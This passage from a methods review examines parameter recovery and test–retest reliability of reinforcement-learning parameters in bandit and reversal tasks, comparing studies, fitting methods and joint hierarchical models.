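Schaaf and colleagues also simulated a second session for each of the 100 people, using the same parameter values as in the first. The two sessions differed only in the outcomes and choices that came up by chance. The correlation between the two sets of estimates is therefore what a retest study should find if people follow the model exactly and their parameters never change. This gives a ceiling for the correlations found in human data, and the same method could give one for comparisons between tasks.

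Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error, predicts this ceiling. As *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* explains, the theory splits each observed score into a true score and an error. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, much like the consistency ICC. Under these assumptions, it equals both the correlation between two sessions and the square of the correlation between observed and true scores. So if the true learning rate is the true score, a recovery correlation of .61 should produce a retest correlation of .61², or .37.

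The next table compares that prediction with the simulated retest correlations. Each cell gives the squared recovery correlation first and the simulated retest correlation second.

| Task and fitting method | β | Gain learning rate | Loss learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit, maximum likelihood | .37 / .54 | .23 / .44 | .62 / .74 |
| Bandit, MAP | .69 / .76 | .37 / .56 | .76 / .85 |
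| Bandit, hierarchical Bayesian | .71 / .81 | .40 / .63 | .76 / .86 |
| Reversal, MAP | .81 / .86 | .55 / .53 | .74 / .78 |
| Reversal, hierarchical Bayesian | .77 / .90 | .55 / .59 | .67 / .83 |

The table omits maximum likelihood retest figures for the reversal task because the published ones are identical to the bandit task's MAP figures, which looks like a copying error.

In 14 of the 15 cells, the estimates were more repeatable than the theory predicts from their accuracy. With only 100 simulated people, chance could explain some of the individual gaps, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect estimates to be more repeatable than predicted.

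### How a reliable estimate can be wrong

In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is the average score they would get over endless independent repetitions of the same measurement. This can differ from their true learning rate. If the fitting method pushes their estimate up every time, that bias is part of their true score and isn't counted as error.

Estimation errors repeat across sessions when they depend on another stable trait of the person. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, choice noise distorted estimates of high learning rates. Two people might share a learning rate of .7 but differ in how noisily they choose. If each person's noise is stable, their estimates will differ in the first session and be much the same in the second as in the first. Researchers running a retest study would conclude that the two people differ reliably in learning rate, when they actually differ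 in noise.

The squared recovery correlation and the simulated retest correlation together show how large this repeating error is. For the gain learning rate in the bandit task, with a MAP fit, the variance in the estimates divides roughly like this:

| Source of variance | How to calculate it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True gain learning rate | Recovery correlation squared | 37% |
| Error that repeats | Simulated retest minus the line above | 19% |
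| Error that is new each session | 1 minus simulated retest | 44% |

The middle row also includes any distortion that depends on the learning rate itself, such as the method squeezing all high rates together. Its share can't be negative except through sampling error, so the squared recovery correlation tends to fall below the simulated retest figure.

Averaging a person's estimates over many sessions would remove the 44 per cent but not the 19 per cent. Even with unlimited sessions, the averaged estimates would correlate with the true gain learning rates at about .8 (the square root of .37/.56). A higher correlation would require a method with smaller repeating errors or, if those errors shrink as the data grow, longer sessions.

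The most extreme case in Schaaf and colleagues' tables is κ in the reversal task, where MAP estimates had a recovery correlation of only .08 but a simulated retest correlation of .56. Almost none of the consistency between simulated sessions came from κ itself. The .56 is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text calls κ's simulated reliability poor, which fits the hierarchical result of .10 better.

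Recovery is only roughly an upper bound on retest reliability, although Karvelis and colleagues describe it as one. When errors don't repeat across sessions, the upper bound is the square of the recovery correlation, which is lower than the correlation itself. When errors do repeat, retest reliability can be higher than the recovery correlation, as with κ. Simulating two sessions gives the upper bound directly and takes little extra work.

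This simulation should use the study's fitting method, because that method can introduce errors shared across sessions. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* notes that errors are probably independent when the researcher fits each session separately, but that fitting the sessions jointly can make the errors correlated.

### Simulated ranges that don't match real people

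A recovery correlation depends on how much the simulated people differ. Suppose a method estimates learning rates with a typical error of 0.15. If the researcher spreads the true values evenly between 0 and 1, the recovery correlation will be about .89. If real people's learning rates have a standard deviation of only 0.10, the same error will give a recovery correlation of about .55. The expected retest reliability falls from .79 to .31.

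Wide parameter ranges are still useful for finding where a method fails. Wilson and Collins recommend trying as wide a range as possible for a completely new model. They suggest using the range from earlier studies for a published model, and the range of the fitted values once a researcher has real data.

Studies differ in the range of parameter values they use to test recovery. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports strong recovery for 200 simulated players with deliberately broad parameter distributions, in which about two-thirds of the learning rates fall between .18 and .82. It also refers to a separate identifiability check on the real data. The anxiety study described above used values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its participants' fitted estimates, which leaves out the most extreme ones.

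Simulating from fitted values can also bias the recovery check. Maximum likelihood estimates include noise, so they vary more than the true values and tend to make recovery look too good, whereas shrunken estimates vary less and tend to make it look too poor.

The combinations of parameter values matter too. If noisy players also tend to be fast learners, drawing each parameter separately will create simulated people unlike the real ones. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, which deals with choices between sooner and later rewards, avoids this problem. The researchers repeatedly picked a real participant at random and took a full set of plausible parameter values for that person, which preserved any relationships between the parameters.

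### People who don't follow the model

In a standard recovery study, the model generates the simulated choices, so they follow it exactly. Wilson and Collins call even successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the mind is likely to be far more complicated than any model a researcher fits.

One of their simulations shows how a small departure from the model can affect parameter estimates. They gave simulated players a habit of favouring one side of the screen and fitted the choices with and without a parameter for it. Without that parameter, the estimates of both the learning rate and β were much less accurate, because the model treated a consistent preference as noise. An ordinary recovery study of the simpler model would not have revealed the problem, since none of its simulated players would have had the habit.

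Real players may depart from the model in larger ways. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that some people in the bandit task may stop learning after a number of trials and stick with one picture. Their learning rate would effectively drop to zero partway through the session. The model has only one learning rate per session, so the estimate would mix the two phases, and it could change on retest if the person stopped learning earlier or later.

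Parameters can also change between sessions. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* reports that average sensitivity to rewards and punishments rose almost threefold between the first session and the second, three days later. Parameter recovery cannot detect such changes, because the researcher sets the simulated values and keeps them fixed.

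### When recovery is good and retest reliability is not

Parameters that recover well in simulation often have much lower retest reliability in people. Karvelis and colleagues compared the two in 39 healthy people, who played a 153-trial game with recommendations from an adviser and repeated it two weeks later. To measure recovery, the researchers simulated the game 20 times from the participants' fitted values. The baseline learning rate had a recovery ICC of .96 but a retest ICC below .5. Retest reliability was substantially lower than recovery for all seven parameters.

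A larger study found a similar gap between recovery and retest reliability. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave five tasks to 548 people and retested 115 of them after two weeks. Recovery correlations were above .75 for most parameters, but average retest reliability was .43 with each session fitted separately. In one task, the recovery check did reveal a problem. The reward sensitivity parameter had a recovery correlation of only .46, and three of the task's four parameters had an estimated retest reliability of zero.

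Schaaf and colleagues also found human retest figures below their simulated ceiling, and they concluded that their participants' learning had changed between sessions. Classical test theory can be used to estimate how much. If the ceiling is .80 and the human retest correlation is .40, the true values in the two sessions should correlate at .40/.80, or .50.

That calculation assumes that the model describes real people as well as it describes simulated ones. Karvelis and colleagues point out that any mismatch between the model and the mind adds measurement error that recovery doesn't include. The real ceiling would then probably be lower than the simulated one, and people might be more stable than the calculation suggests. A gap between recovery and retest reliability therefore can't be explained by a task and fitting method that are too imprecise even for people who follow the model. The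 people may have changed, or the model may have described them poorly.

Researchers can narrow this down by simulating people who break the model's assumptions in plausible ways, such as by no longer learning halfway through the task, and fitting the standard model to their choices. If simulated people who behave the same way in every session show retest reliability as low as that of real participants, a change in learning rate isn't needed to explain the human result.

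## What happens when the same people are tested twice on bandit and reversal tasks

Retest studies of bandit and reversal tasks give conflicting results. In some, learning rates were about as stable as scores on a short reasoning test. In others, a person's learning rate in the first session barely predicted their learning rate in the second.

### Two tasks, five weeks apart

Schaaf and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. One group played the bandit task and another played a 250-trial reversal task, and both groups played again five weeks later. The reversal task included stretches with nothing to learn, because both options won half the time.

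Many people didn't return for the second session. Of the 142 who finished the first bandit session, 93 finished the second, and the researchers analysed data from 69. For the reversal task, the numbers were 154, 64 and 47. The researchers removed anyone who, in either session, chose the better option on fewer than 55 per cent of trials or ran out of time on more than a fifth of them. They also removed people who said they had misunderstood the task.

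The table shows the consistency ICCs for the model with separate learning rates for gains and losses.

| Task | Fitting method | β | Gain learning rate | Loss learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | Maximum likelihood | .08 | .12 | .16 |
| Bandit | MAP, with a prior from the group | .38 | .24 | .21 |
| Bandit | Hierarchical Bayesian | .42 | .22 | .22 |
| Reversal | Maximum likelihood | about 0 | .10 | .40 |
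| Reversal | MAP, with a prior from the group | .53 | about 0 | .40 |
| Reversal | Hierarchical Bayesian | .61 | about 0 | .56 |

On Koo and Li's scale, only three of these 18 figures reach "moderate", and all three come from the reversal task. The same participants produced stable scores on the personality scales (ICCs of .67 to .93) and the reasoning test (.60), so general carelessness can't explain the low figures.

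The gain learning rate had a fairly low ceiling, because even simulated players whose parameters never changed had a retest correlation of only about .6. The result for the loss learning rate in the bandit task is more surprising, because its simulated ceiling was .86 with hierarchical fitting and the retest correlation in real people was about a quarter of that.

Simple counts of what people did were often more reliable than the parameters. In the bandit task, the ICC was .53 for the tendency to repeat a choice after a win and .48 for the tendency to switch after a loss, both higher than the ICC of any parameter in the table for that task. In the reversal task, the corresponding ICCs were .62 and .54. Accuracy, the share of choices of the better option, was less stable, with an ICC of .23 in the bandit task and .50 in the reversal task.

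People kept their habit of repeating winning choices while their estimated gain learning rates changed a lot, probably because learning rate and choice noise trade off against each other. The number of repeated choices reflects the combined effect of the two parameters. Fitting the model divides that effect between them, and the division can differ between sessions even when the behaviour is the same.

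The learning rates still reflected something about how a person played in a given session. In the two-rate model, players with higher gain learning rates repeated winning choices more often, whichever fitting method the researchers used. But much of what the rates reflected didn't last until the next session.

### Learning rates that held up over two weeks

Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, found much more stable learning rates. They had 50 healthy adults in London, aged 19 to 38, play a "restless" bandit task twice, two weeks apart. The odds in this task drift throughout the game. On each of 200 trials, participants picked one of four boxes, which could contain a win, a loss, both or neither.

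The best-fitting model had a learning rate and an outcome sensitivity for rewards, another pair for punishments, and a "lapse" parameter for choices made at random. The researchers fitted each session separately with a hierarchical Bayesian method, partly to avoid inflating the reliability figures. They left out three people whose choices fitted two or more quite different parameter values about equally well.

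| Parameter | Agreement ICC | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learning rate | .60 | .38 to .75 |
| Punishment learning rate | .63 | .42 to .77 |
| Reward sensitivity | .52 | .26 to .70 |
| Punishment sensitivity | .45 | .20 to .65 |
| Lapse | .01 | −.08 to .14 |

The lapse parameter varied little between people in the first session and recovered poorly in simulation, so Mkrtchian and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from it. Fitting one model to both sessions at once gave higher reliability estimates for the other four parameters, from .64 to .85, because of how that model pools the data.

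Here the parameters were about as reliable as simple counts. The tendency to repeat a choice had an ICC of .46 after a win, .54 after a loss, and .66 when the box was empty.

The same people also completed a gambling task with nothing to learn. They chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, and never found out how the gambles turned out. The researchers fitted a model from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks and losses. The ICC was .68 for loss aversion (the extra weight a person gives to losses), .78 for risk aversion and .80 for inverse temperature.

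The same people were tested over the same two weeks, so a general change in how they made decisions can't explain why the learning parameters were less stable. Learning may vary more from day to day, or the bandit task may measure it less precisely. The gambling task had one clear advantage because the researchers adjusted the offers to make each person's choices close calls, which reveal more about someone's preferences than choices that nearly everyone makes the same way.

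### Predicting the second session from the first

Mkrtchian and colleagues also tested whether the parameters estimated from a person's first session could predict that person's choices in the second. They ran the model on each person's second session with the first-session parameters and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice the person made.

People's own parameters correctly predicted an average of 42 per cent of their choices, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four boxes. They also predicted those choices better than other participants' parameters did, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the whole group's average parameters.

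The group average is harder to beat than other participants' parameters, because some of those come from unusual players and predict most people badly. A model can also predict choices well above chance because most people learn in roughly the same way. So a learning rate with an ICC of .60, which is good on Cicchetti's scale, may still add little to a prediction that already uses the typical learning rate. With 47 people, the test could have missed a small advantage over the group average.

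In the gambling task, people's own parameters predicted their second-session choices better than the group-average parameters did. Predictions from people's own parameters were 68 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Reversal tasks, one to two weeks apart

Waltmann and colleagues retested 40 healthy adults after one week and analysed data from 38 of them. Each person played a different version of the 160-trial reversal task on each day. The winning model had one learning rate, separate sensitivities to wins and losses, and double updating.

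The parameters' reliability depended heavily on the fitting method. It was very poor with maximum likelihood, poor to moderate with a weak prior, and fair to excellent with expectation–maximisation. Schaaf and colleagues report that the learning rates in this study had reliabilities from .16 to .59, depending on the method. Fitting both sessions together gave the highest reliabilities.

The reliability of simple scores also varied a lot. The ICC was .77 for switching after a loss and .60 for switching after a win, but only .41 for accuracy and .35 for perseveration, the tendency to stick with the wrong card after two losses in a row.

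Waltmann and colleagues also compared odd and even trials within a session, which helps to separate measurement noise from real change between sessions. The table shows the within-session correlations adjusted to the values expected from a full-length session.

| Score | Odd against even trials, second session | First session against second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | .91 | .41 |
| Staying after a loss | .82 | .79 |

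A person's reaction to losses was almost as consistent across the week as within a single session. Accuracy was very consistent within a session but much less so a week later. This drop may reflect real change, but luck could also produce it. If the better card loses several times in a row, the player will do badly on both odd and even trials, and may have better luck the following week. In this study, the share of misleading outcomes differed between sessions.

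Williams and colleagues repeated this analysis with a larger group. They recruited participants online, had them play a 150-trial reversal task, and retested them after 12.5 days on average. In the final sample of 150 people, the same model fitted best. When they fitted it with expectation–maximisation, all its parameters had good to excellent reliability on Cicchetti's scale (.60 or above). Fitting the same choices with maximum likelihood gave poor reliability (below .40). The learning rate was less reliable than the two sensitivities, and they suggest this was because people were still working out how quickly to adjust to the task.

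The sample of 150 excludes 58 people who performed no better than chance in at least one session, more than a quarter of those who had passed the earlier checks. The good reliability therefore applies to people who perform the task competently in both sessions.

### Less favourable results from other samples

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz retested 175 people on three bandit tasks after six weeks. Their models assume that people track how much each option pays and how uncertain they are about it. The main parameters describe how people choose, so they are closer to β than to a learning rate.

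Hierarchical Bayesian fits to a 200-trial restless bandit gave an ICC of .47 for the inverse temperature and .51 for a parameter describing how strongly people seek out or avoid uncertain options. The same kind of fit to a two-option task made up of short rounds gave identical ICCs for the corresponding parameters.

The third task, the Horizon task, scored much lower, at .11 and .30. Its parameters are differences between a condition where players have one free choice and a condition where they have six. Difference scores, such as the flanker effect, are often unreliable.

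How often a person switched options was more reliable than any of the model's parameters, with ICCs of .56 to .69 across the three tasks. Witte and colleagues describe the parameters' reliability as mediocre at best.

Kalender, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior for Decisional Flexibility*, had 179 adults, some with schizophrenia or related disorders, play a two-option bandit task with reversals. They used two models, one that describes choices as a mixture of strategies and one that infers which option a player currently believes is better. ICCs were .30 to .61 for the parameters and .24 to .54 for simple measures of behaviour. These ranges overlap heavily, and Kalender and colleagues conclude that the parameters were no more reliable than the simple measures. Reliability was generally higher in healthy adults, but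 not significantly so.

Vrizzi, Najar and colleagues left the longest gap between sessions, about five months, in *Behavioral, computational and self-reported measures of reward and punishment sensitivity*. Group averages for both behaviour and model parameters were very similar in the two sessions, but reliability for individuals was "surprisingly low", which is another example of the reliability paradox.

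Reliability can be poor even when the gap between sessions is short. Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, retested 49 people after about three days. Their reversal task was harder than most. On each of 125 trials, players chose one of three columns of pictures. One picture in the display was the target, and the column containing it won 80 per cent of the time, while the others won 20 per cent of the time. The target changed without warning every 20 to 30 trials.

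Standard reinforcement-learning models described these choices poorly, and a hidden Markov model did better. It calculates how likely each picture is to be the target, and one of its parameters is the player's belief about how often the target changes. That belief can affect choices in a similar way to a learning rate, because someone who expects frequent changes will give up on an option sooner after a loss.

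In simulations, this parameter recovered very well, with a correlation of .91 between true and fitted values. If the estimation errors didn't repeat across sessions, retest reliability for people who never changed should have been about .83 (.91 squared). The actual ICC was .48, with a confidence interval from .21 to .67. The ICCs for the other two parameters were .24 and about zero, and the ICC for accuracy was .28. In the same people, scores for stress, anxiety, depression and other questionnaire measures had ICCs of .75 to .93.

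### The studies side by side

The table lists the main parameter results, using each study's separate fits to the two sessions where it also reported joint fits.

| Study | Task | People analysed and interval | Model and fitting method | ICCs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guitart-Masip and colleagues | Three-option reversal, 125 trials | 49, three days | Hidden Markov model | Expected change .48; others .24 and about 0 |
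| Waltmann and colleagues | Reversal, 160 trials | 38, one week | One learning rate and two sensitivities; expectation–maximisation | Fair to excellent; very poor with maximum likelihood |
| Williams and colleagues | Reversal, 150 trials | 150, 12.5 days | One learning rate and two sensitivities; expectation–maximisation | Good to excellent; poor with maximum likelihood |
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Restless four-option bandit, 200 trials | 47, two weeks | Two learning rates, two sensitivities and lapse; hierarchical Bayesian | Learning rates .60 and .63; sensitivities .52 and .45; lapse .01 |
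| Schaaf and colleagues | Bandit, 160 trials | 69, five weeks | Two learning rates and β; hierarchical Bayesian | β .42; gain rate .22; loss rate .22 |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Reversal, 250 trials | 47, five weeks | Two learning rates and β; hierarchical Bayesian | β .61; gain rate about 0; loss rate .56 |
| Witte and colleagues | Restless four-option bandit, 200 trials | 175, six weeks | β and response to uncertainty; hierarchical Bayesian | β .47; response to uncertainty .51 |
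| Vrizzi and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning task | About five months | Reinforcement-learning model | "Surprisingly low" |
| Kalender and colleagues | Two-option bandit with reversals | 179 | Strategy regression and hidden Markov model | .30 to .61 |

The choice of ICC doesn't explain the disagreement. The three most favourable studies used the stricter agreement form, while Schaaf and colleagues used the consistency form and still found lower reliability.

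### Fitting method and model

Researchers can test the effect of the fitting method directly by fitting the same choices in several ways. In three of these studies, maximum likelihood usually gave much lower reliability than methods that use information from the group. In Schaaf and colleagues' reversal task, the same data gave an ICC for β of about zero with maximum likelihood and .61 with a method that uses group information. Anyone who used only maximum likelihood would have concluded that people's choice noise was completely unstable.

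Data cleaning can also affect reliability. Schaaf and colleagues cite an earlier study of a two-stage choice task in which the reliability of learning rates ranged from −.20 to .95, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data and fitted the model. The average was between .40 and .45. With a range that wide, a team could report almost any conclusion by choosing one analysis, and two teams with similar results can disagree mainly because they emphasise different analyses.

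But the fitting method can't explain the whole disagreement. Mkrtchian and colleagues found ICCs of about .6 for learning rates, while Schaaf and colleagues found .22 in their bandit task, even though both teams used hierarchical Bayesian methods and fitted each session separately.

Reliability also depends on which model is fitted to the data. Waltmann et al. and Williams et al. each compared their winning model with the best model that used inverse temperatures. In both studies, the model with inverse temperatures had at least one parameter with poor reliability, even when fitted with expectation–maximisation. Schaaf et al. fitted only models with inverse temperatures, which may have lowered their reliability estimates.

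It is hard to say which feature of the model was responsible, because the versions with inverse temperatures also had a second learning rate and the extra parameter κ. There is some evidence that κ lowers reliability. When Schaaf and colleagues added it to their hierarchical model of the reversal task, the ICC for the loss learning rate fell from .56 to .28. Having two learning rates doesn't always make them unreliable, since Mkrtchian and colleagues also had two and both were fairly stable. Schaaf and colleagues' data are public, so another team could fit the sensitivity model to the same choices and see how much of the gap disappears.

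In a predictive-inference task, people state what they expect before each outcome. Researchers can calculate the learning rate from how far the next prediction moves towards the latest outcome, without estimating β. Schaaf and colleagues cite a study that used this approach and found reliabilities of .74 to .82. At least some ways of learning from outcomes therefore seem stable over time when researchers can observe expectations directly, which suggests that inferring learning rates from choices is part of the reliability problem.

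### Who gets excluded

Excluding people who guess can lower an ICC if they guess in both sessions, or raise it if they guess in only one. Suppose 90 competent players have β values with a mean of 4, a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, which gives an ICC of .50. Suppose another ten players have a true β of zero whenever they guess, with the same measurement noise.

| Players in the sample | ICC for β |
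| --- | --- |
| 90 competent players | .50 |
| The same 90, plus ten who guess in both sessions | .70 |
| The same 90, plus ten who guess in one session only, five in each | .32 |

People who guess throughout both sessions differ from the rest of the sample by a large and stable amount, so including them makes the measure look more reliable, even though it ranks the other 90 people no better. People who guess in only one session add large changes between sessions.

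Waltmann and colleagues excluded their two chance-level players partly because including them might have inflated reliability in this way. Williams and colleagues excluded people who were at chance in either session, which would remove both kinds of guesser, so dropping these 58 people could have raised or lowered reliability. They could find out which by recalculating the ICCs with those people included.

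Exclusions don't distinguish very well between the studies that found good reliability and those that didn't. Schaaf and colleagues also removed poor performers and found low reliability. Mkrtchian and colleagues removed only three people, for problems with their estimates, and reached the same conclusions about reliability with those three included. They suspect that some of the players they kept performed at chance.

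Drop-out may also have lowered the ICC by leaving a more uniform group. Fewer than a third of the people who finished Schaaf and colleagues' first reversal session were included in the analysis, and those who returned after five weeks may have been more alike than those who started, for example because they were all fairly conscientious. The retest data can't be used to check this, because the people who left have no second session.

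### How many people a retest study needs

Williams and colleagues used simulation to find how many people a study needs for stable estimates of its variance components. For each measure, they created 1,000 artificial datasets of 300 people, with the same relationship between sessions as in their real data. They then recalculated the shares of variance at every sample size from 10 to 300 and recorded the size beyond which each share stayed within .05 of its value in the real data.

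The table gives the sample size by which 80 per cent of the datasets had settled. Each figure is the median across several measures.

| Share of the variance | Model parameters | Simple behavioural scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between people | 68 | 167 |
| Between sessions | 20 | 34 |
| Error | 45 | 103 |

A study would need about 264 people to estimate the between-person share of a model parameter to within .025 instead of .05.

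Even these figures are more optimistic than they look. Williams and colleagues calculated the between-person share from each person's average over two sessions, which still contains some noise. With two sessions and little change in the group average, the ICC is roughly their between-person share minus their error share. If the between-person share is .05 too high, the error share is about .05 too low, and the ICC is off by about .10. A sample of 68 would therefore usually place the ICC within about .10 of the right value.

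The required sample also grows when a measure is less reliable. When Williams and colleagues added noise to the second session, most of the variance component estimates did not stabilise even with 300 people. If the true ICC is .50, the standard formula gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±.22 with 47 people and ±.12 with 150. A margin of ±.10 requires about 220 people, more than any study in the comparison table analysed.

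Small samples make an ICC uncertain but don't consistently raise or lower it, so they can explain scattered results better than a steady difference. Some of the differences here could easily be due to chance. For example, the loss learning rate in Schaaf and colleagues' reversal task (.56) and the punishment learning rate in Mkrtchian and colleagues' bandit task (.63) are well within each other's margins of error.

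The differences in reliability for gain learning rates are harder to attribute to chance. If the true reliabilities were equal, a gap as large as the one between Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task (.22) and Mkrtchian and colleagues' (.60) would occur about once in 70 comparisons. For the reversal task, where reliability was about zero, the gap would occur roughly once in a thousand. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence for a real difference, because the comparisons were chosen for their large gaps. Still, the largest samples also disagree. Williams and colleagues found good to excellent reliability in 150 people, while Witte and colleagues, with 175, and Kalender and colleagues, with 179, mostly found values nearer .5 or below.

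When a large sample isn't practical, Williams and colleagues suggest collecting much more data from each person. That would make each person's estimates more precise, but a small sample would still leave the population ICC uncertain.

### The length of the gap

The time between sessions may explain why the results differ. The three favourable studies retested people within about two weeks, and three of the less favourable ones waited at least five weeks. Mkrtchian and colleagues also mention an earlier study of adolescents that found poor reliability for learning rates after six months, though it used a different task, model and age group.

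The pattern has exceptions. Guitart-Masip and colleagues waited only three days and found some of the lowest reliability figures, although their task was unusually hard. Witte and colleagues waited six weeks and found an ICC of .47 for β, slightly above the .42 that Schaaf and colleagues found in their bandit task after five weeks. In Schaaf and colleagues' reversal task, also repeated after five weeks, β and the loss learning rate were moderately stable, but people's gain learning rates in the second session were unrelated to those in the first. The gap between sessions could still matter if some parameters change faster than others, but it can't be the only cause of the differences in reliability.

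The retest data can't isolate the effect of time, because every study with a longer gap also differed in other ways. Schaaf and colleagues and Mkrtchian and colleagues used different intervals, but their participants, tasks and models differed too. One team tested people online with pairs of pictures that had fixed odds, and the other recruited from a university's participant pool and used four boxes with drifting odds. To isolate the effect of time, a team would have to test one large group at least three times, perhaps at the start, after two weeks and after five, with the same task and model throughout.

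## How pooling data across sessions changes the reliability figure

Mkrtchian and colleagues reported a reliability of .63 for the punishment learning rate in their bandit task when they fitted each session separately, and .85 when they fitted both sessions together. Both analyses used the same choices from the same players. The figures differ because they measure different things, although researchers call both reliability.

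### Three correlations with one name

| Correlation | How researchers get it | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between separate estimates | Fit each session on its own, then correlate the two sets of estimates | How well one session's estimate predicts the next session's estimate |
| Inside the joint model | Fit both sessions together and estimate the correlation between people's true values as part of the model | How far people's true values keep their order |
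| Between jointly fitted estimates | Fit both sessions together, take out each person's two estimates and correlate them | A mixture of real stability and the model's own pull on the estimates |

Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*, describe a typical joint model. Each person has two learning rates, one per session, and these pairs follow a two-dimensional bell curve after a transformation that lets a learning rate take any value. The curve has a mean and a spread for each session, plus a correlation between the sessions. Before fitting, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so the model doesn't assume that people stay the same.

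### A worked example

Suppose people's true parameter values have a variance of 1 in each session and correlate .5 between sessions. Each session has a limited number of choices, which adds an error variance of 1 to each estimate.

Fitting the sessions separately gives estimates with a variance of 2, half of which is error. The errors in the two sessions are unrelated, so they add nothing to the covariance, which stays at .5. The correlation between the estimates is therefore .5/2, or .25.

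A correct joint model can recover the true correlation. It uses the choices within each session to estimate how precisely they determine a person's value, and therefore how much of the variance is error. Removing that error leaves a variance of 1, and dividing the covariance of .5 by 1 gives a correlation of .5. Dividing a retest correlation by its simulated ceiling makes the same correction (here .25/.50), but the joint model makes it while estimating everything else.

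The joint model also returns an estimate for each person in each session, and here it uses both sessions' data. Measured from the group average, the first-session estimate is

0.47 × (first-session result) + 0.13 × (second-session result)

The second-session estimate swaps the two weights. If Anna's results are 2 above average in the first session and exactly average in the second, separate hierarchical fitting shrinks them to 1 and 0. The joint model gives 0.93 and 0.27, which are closer together. Across the group, the jointly fitted estimates correlate .69, well above the true correlation of .5.

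This extra shrinkage makes the estimates slightly more accurate, raising their correlation with the true values from .71 to .73. But the retest correlation rises from .25 to .69, which looks like a far bigger improvement.

The next table keeps the true correlation at .5 and changes only the amount of noise.

| Error variance per session | Between separate estimates | Inside the joint model | Between jointly fitted estimates | Jointly fitted estimates against true values |
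| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .50 | .50 | .50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | .40 | .50 | .59 | .90 |
| 1 | .25 | .50 | .69 | .73 |
| 4 | .10 | .50 | .76 | .48 |

As the data get noisier, the jointly fitted estimates become less accurate but more alike across sessions. Each estimate then depends more on data from the other session, so a person's two estimates share more information.

If the true values correlate 1 across the two sessions, the jointly fitted estimates do too, however noisy the data. The model then treats the two sessions as one long session and gives each person the same estimate for both, apart from any shift in the group average. With an error variance of 4, those estimates would correlate only .58 with the true values.

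Using the wrong reliability figure could lead a researcher to recruit too few people. Suppose a researcher wants to relate a one-session estimate to a perfectly reliable questionnaire, and the lasting part of the parameter correlates .5 with the questionnaire score. With the separate-estimate reliability of .25, the classical formula for measurement error predicts an observed correlation of .25. The study would need about 123 people to detect that correlation four times out of five. A researcher who used .69 in the formula instead would expect a correlation of .41 and recruit about 43 people.

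### Simulations with known answers

Schaaf and colleagues tried joint fitting on simulated players whose parameters never changed. The model's four parameters were two learning rates, β, and κ, which sets the weaker update for the unchosen option. In both tasks, each parameter's estimates correlated between .97 and .99 across sessions.

The estimates' correlations with the true values were much lower. Seven of the eight lay between .55 and .80, and the other, for κ in the bandit task, was .36, even though the estimates of κ in that task had a retest correlation of .98. The worked example predicts this pattern for people who never change.

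Schaaf and colleagues found slightly poorer recovery with joint fitting than with separate fits, although joint fitting should also have made the estimates somewhat more accurate. The comparison isn't exact, because they had to raise the average κ from .2 to .5 to get the joint model to converge.

They concluded that joint modelling may estimate retest reliability well, perhaps with some inflation. But a simulation in which nobody's parameters change between sessions can hardly reveal inflation, because the true correlation is already 1, so testing for it requires simulated people whose parameters do change.

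Waltmann and colleagues ran that kind of test on 500 simulated datasets, each with 38 people who completed 160 trials in each of two sessions. Each person had a true tendency to make one of two responses, and these tendencies correlated at .3, .5, .7 or .9 across sessions. The researchers then compared several ways of recovering the correlation from the responses.

| Method | Result for two-option responses |
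| --- | --- |
| Simple averages, or a separate model for each session | Substantially too low |
| Individual estimates from a joint model | Moderately too high |
| Correlation calculated inside the joint model | No obvious bias |

All the methods were reasonably accurate for simulated reaction times, which carry more information per trial than a yes-or-no response. The errors were in the same directions but smaller.

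These results support the worked example. The correlation between the separate estimates is "too low" only as a measure of the correlation between people's true tendencies, because the estimates contain noise. It correctly describes how repeatable those estimates are. The simulated people had fixed tendencies and didn't learn, so the test doesn't show how well a joint model separates a learning rate from β.

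Waltmann and colleagues also simulated choices in their reversal task, using parameters from their human participants, and fitted them in three ways. The average ICC for the learning rate was .19 with maximum likelihood, .24 with a weak prior and .71 with expectation–maximisation. Because the simulated choices were the same each time, the difference comes entirely from the fitting method.

All three correlations appear in their analysis of simple scores from real players. The table shows ICCs, which follow the same logic.

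| Score | Separate models | Jointly fitted estimates | Inside the joint model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | .42 | .66 | .53 |
| Switching after a win | .59 | .77 | .69 |
| Switching after a loss | .79 | .97 | .92 |
| Perseveration | .25 | .72 | .71 |
| Reaction time after wins minus after losses | .45 | .75 | .63 |

In every row, the figure from inside the joint model lies between the other two, as in the worked example.

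The joint model's correlation of .71 between sessions for perseveration looks doubtful. Comparing odd and even trials in the second session gave a reliability of .78 for this score, which suggests fairly little noise. Correcting the observed correlation between sessions for that noise (.25 divided by .78) gives a true correlation of about .32, less than half the joint model's estimate. With only 38 people, either estimate could be well off.

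### The case for joint models

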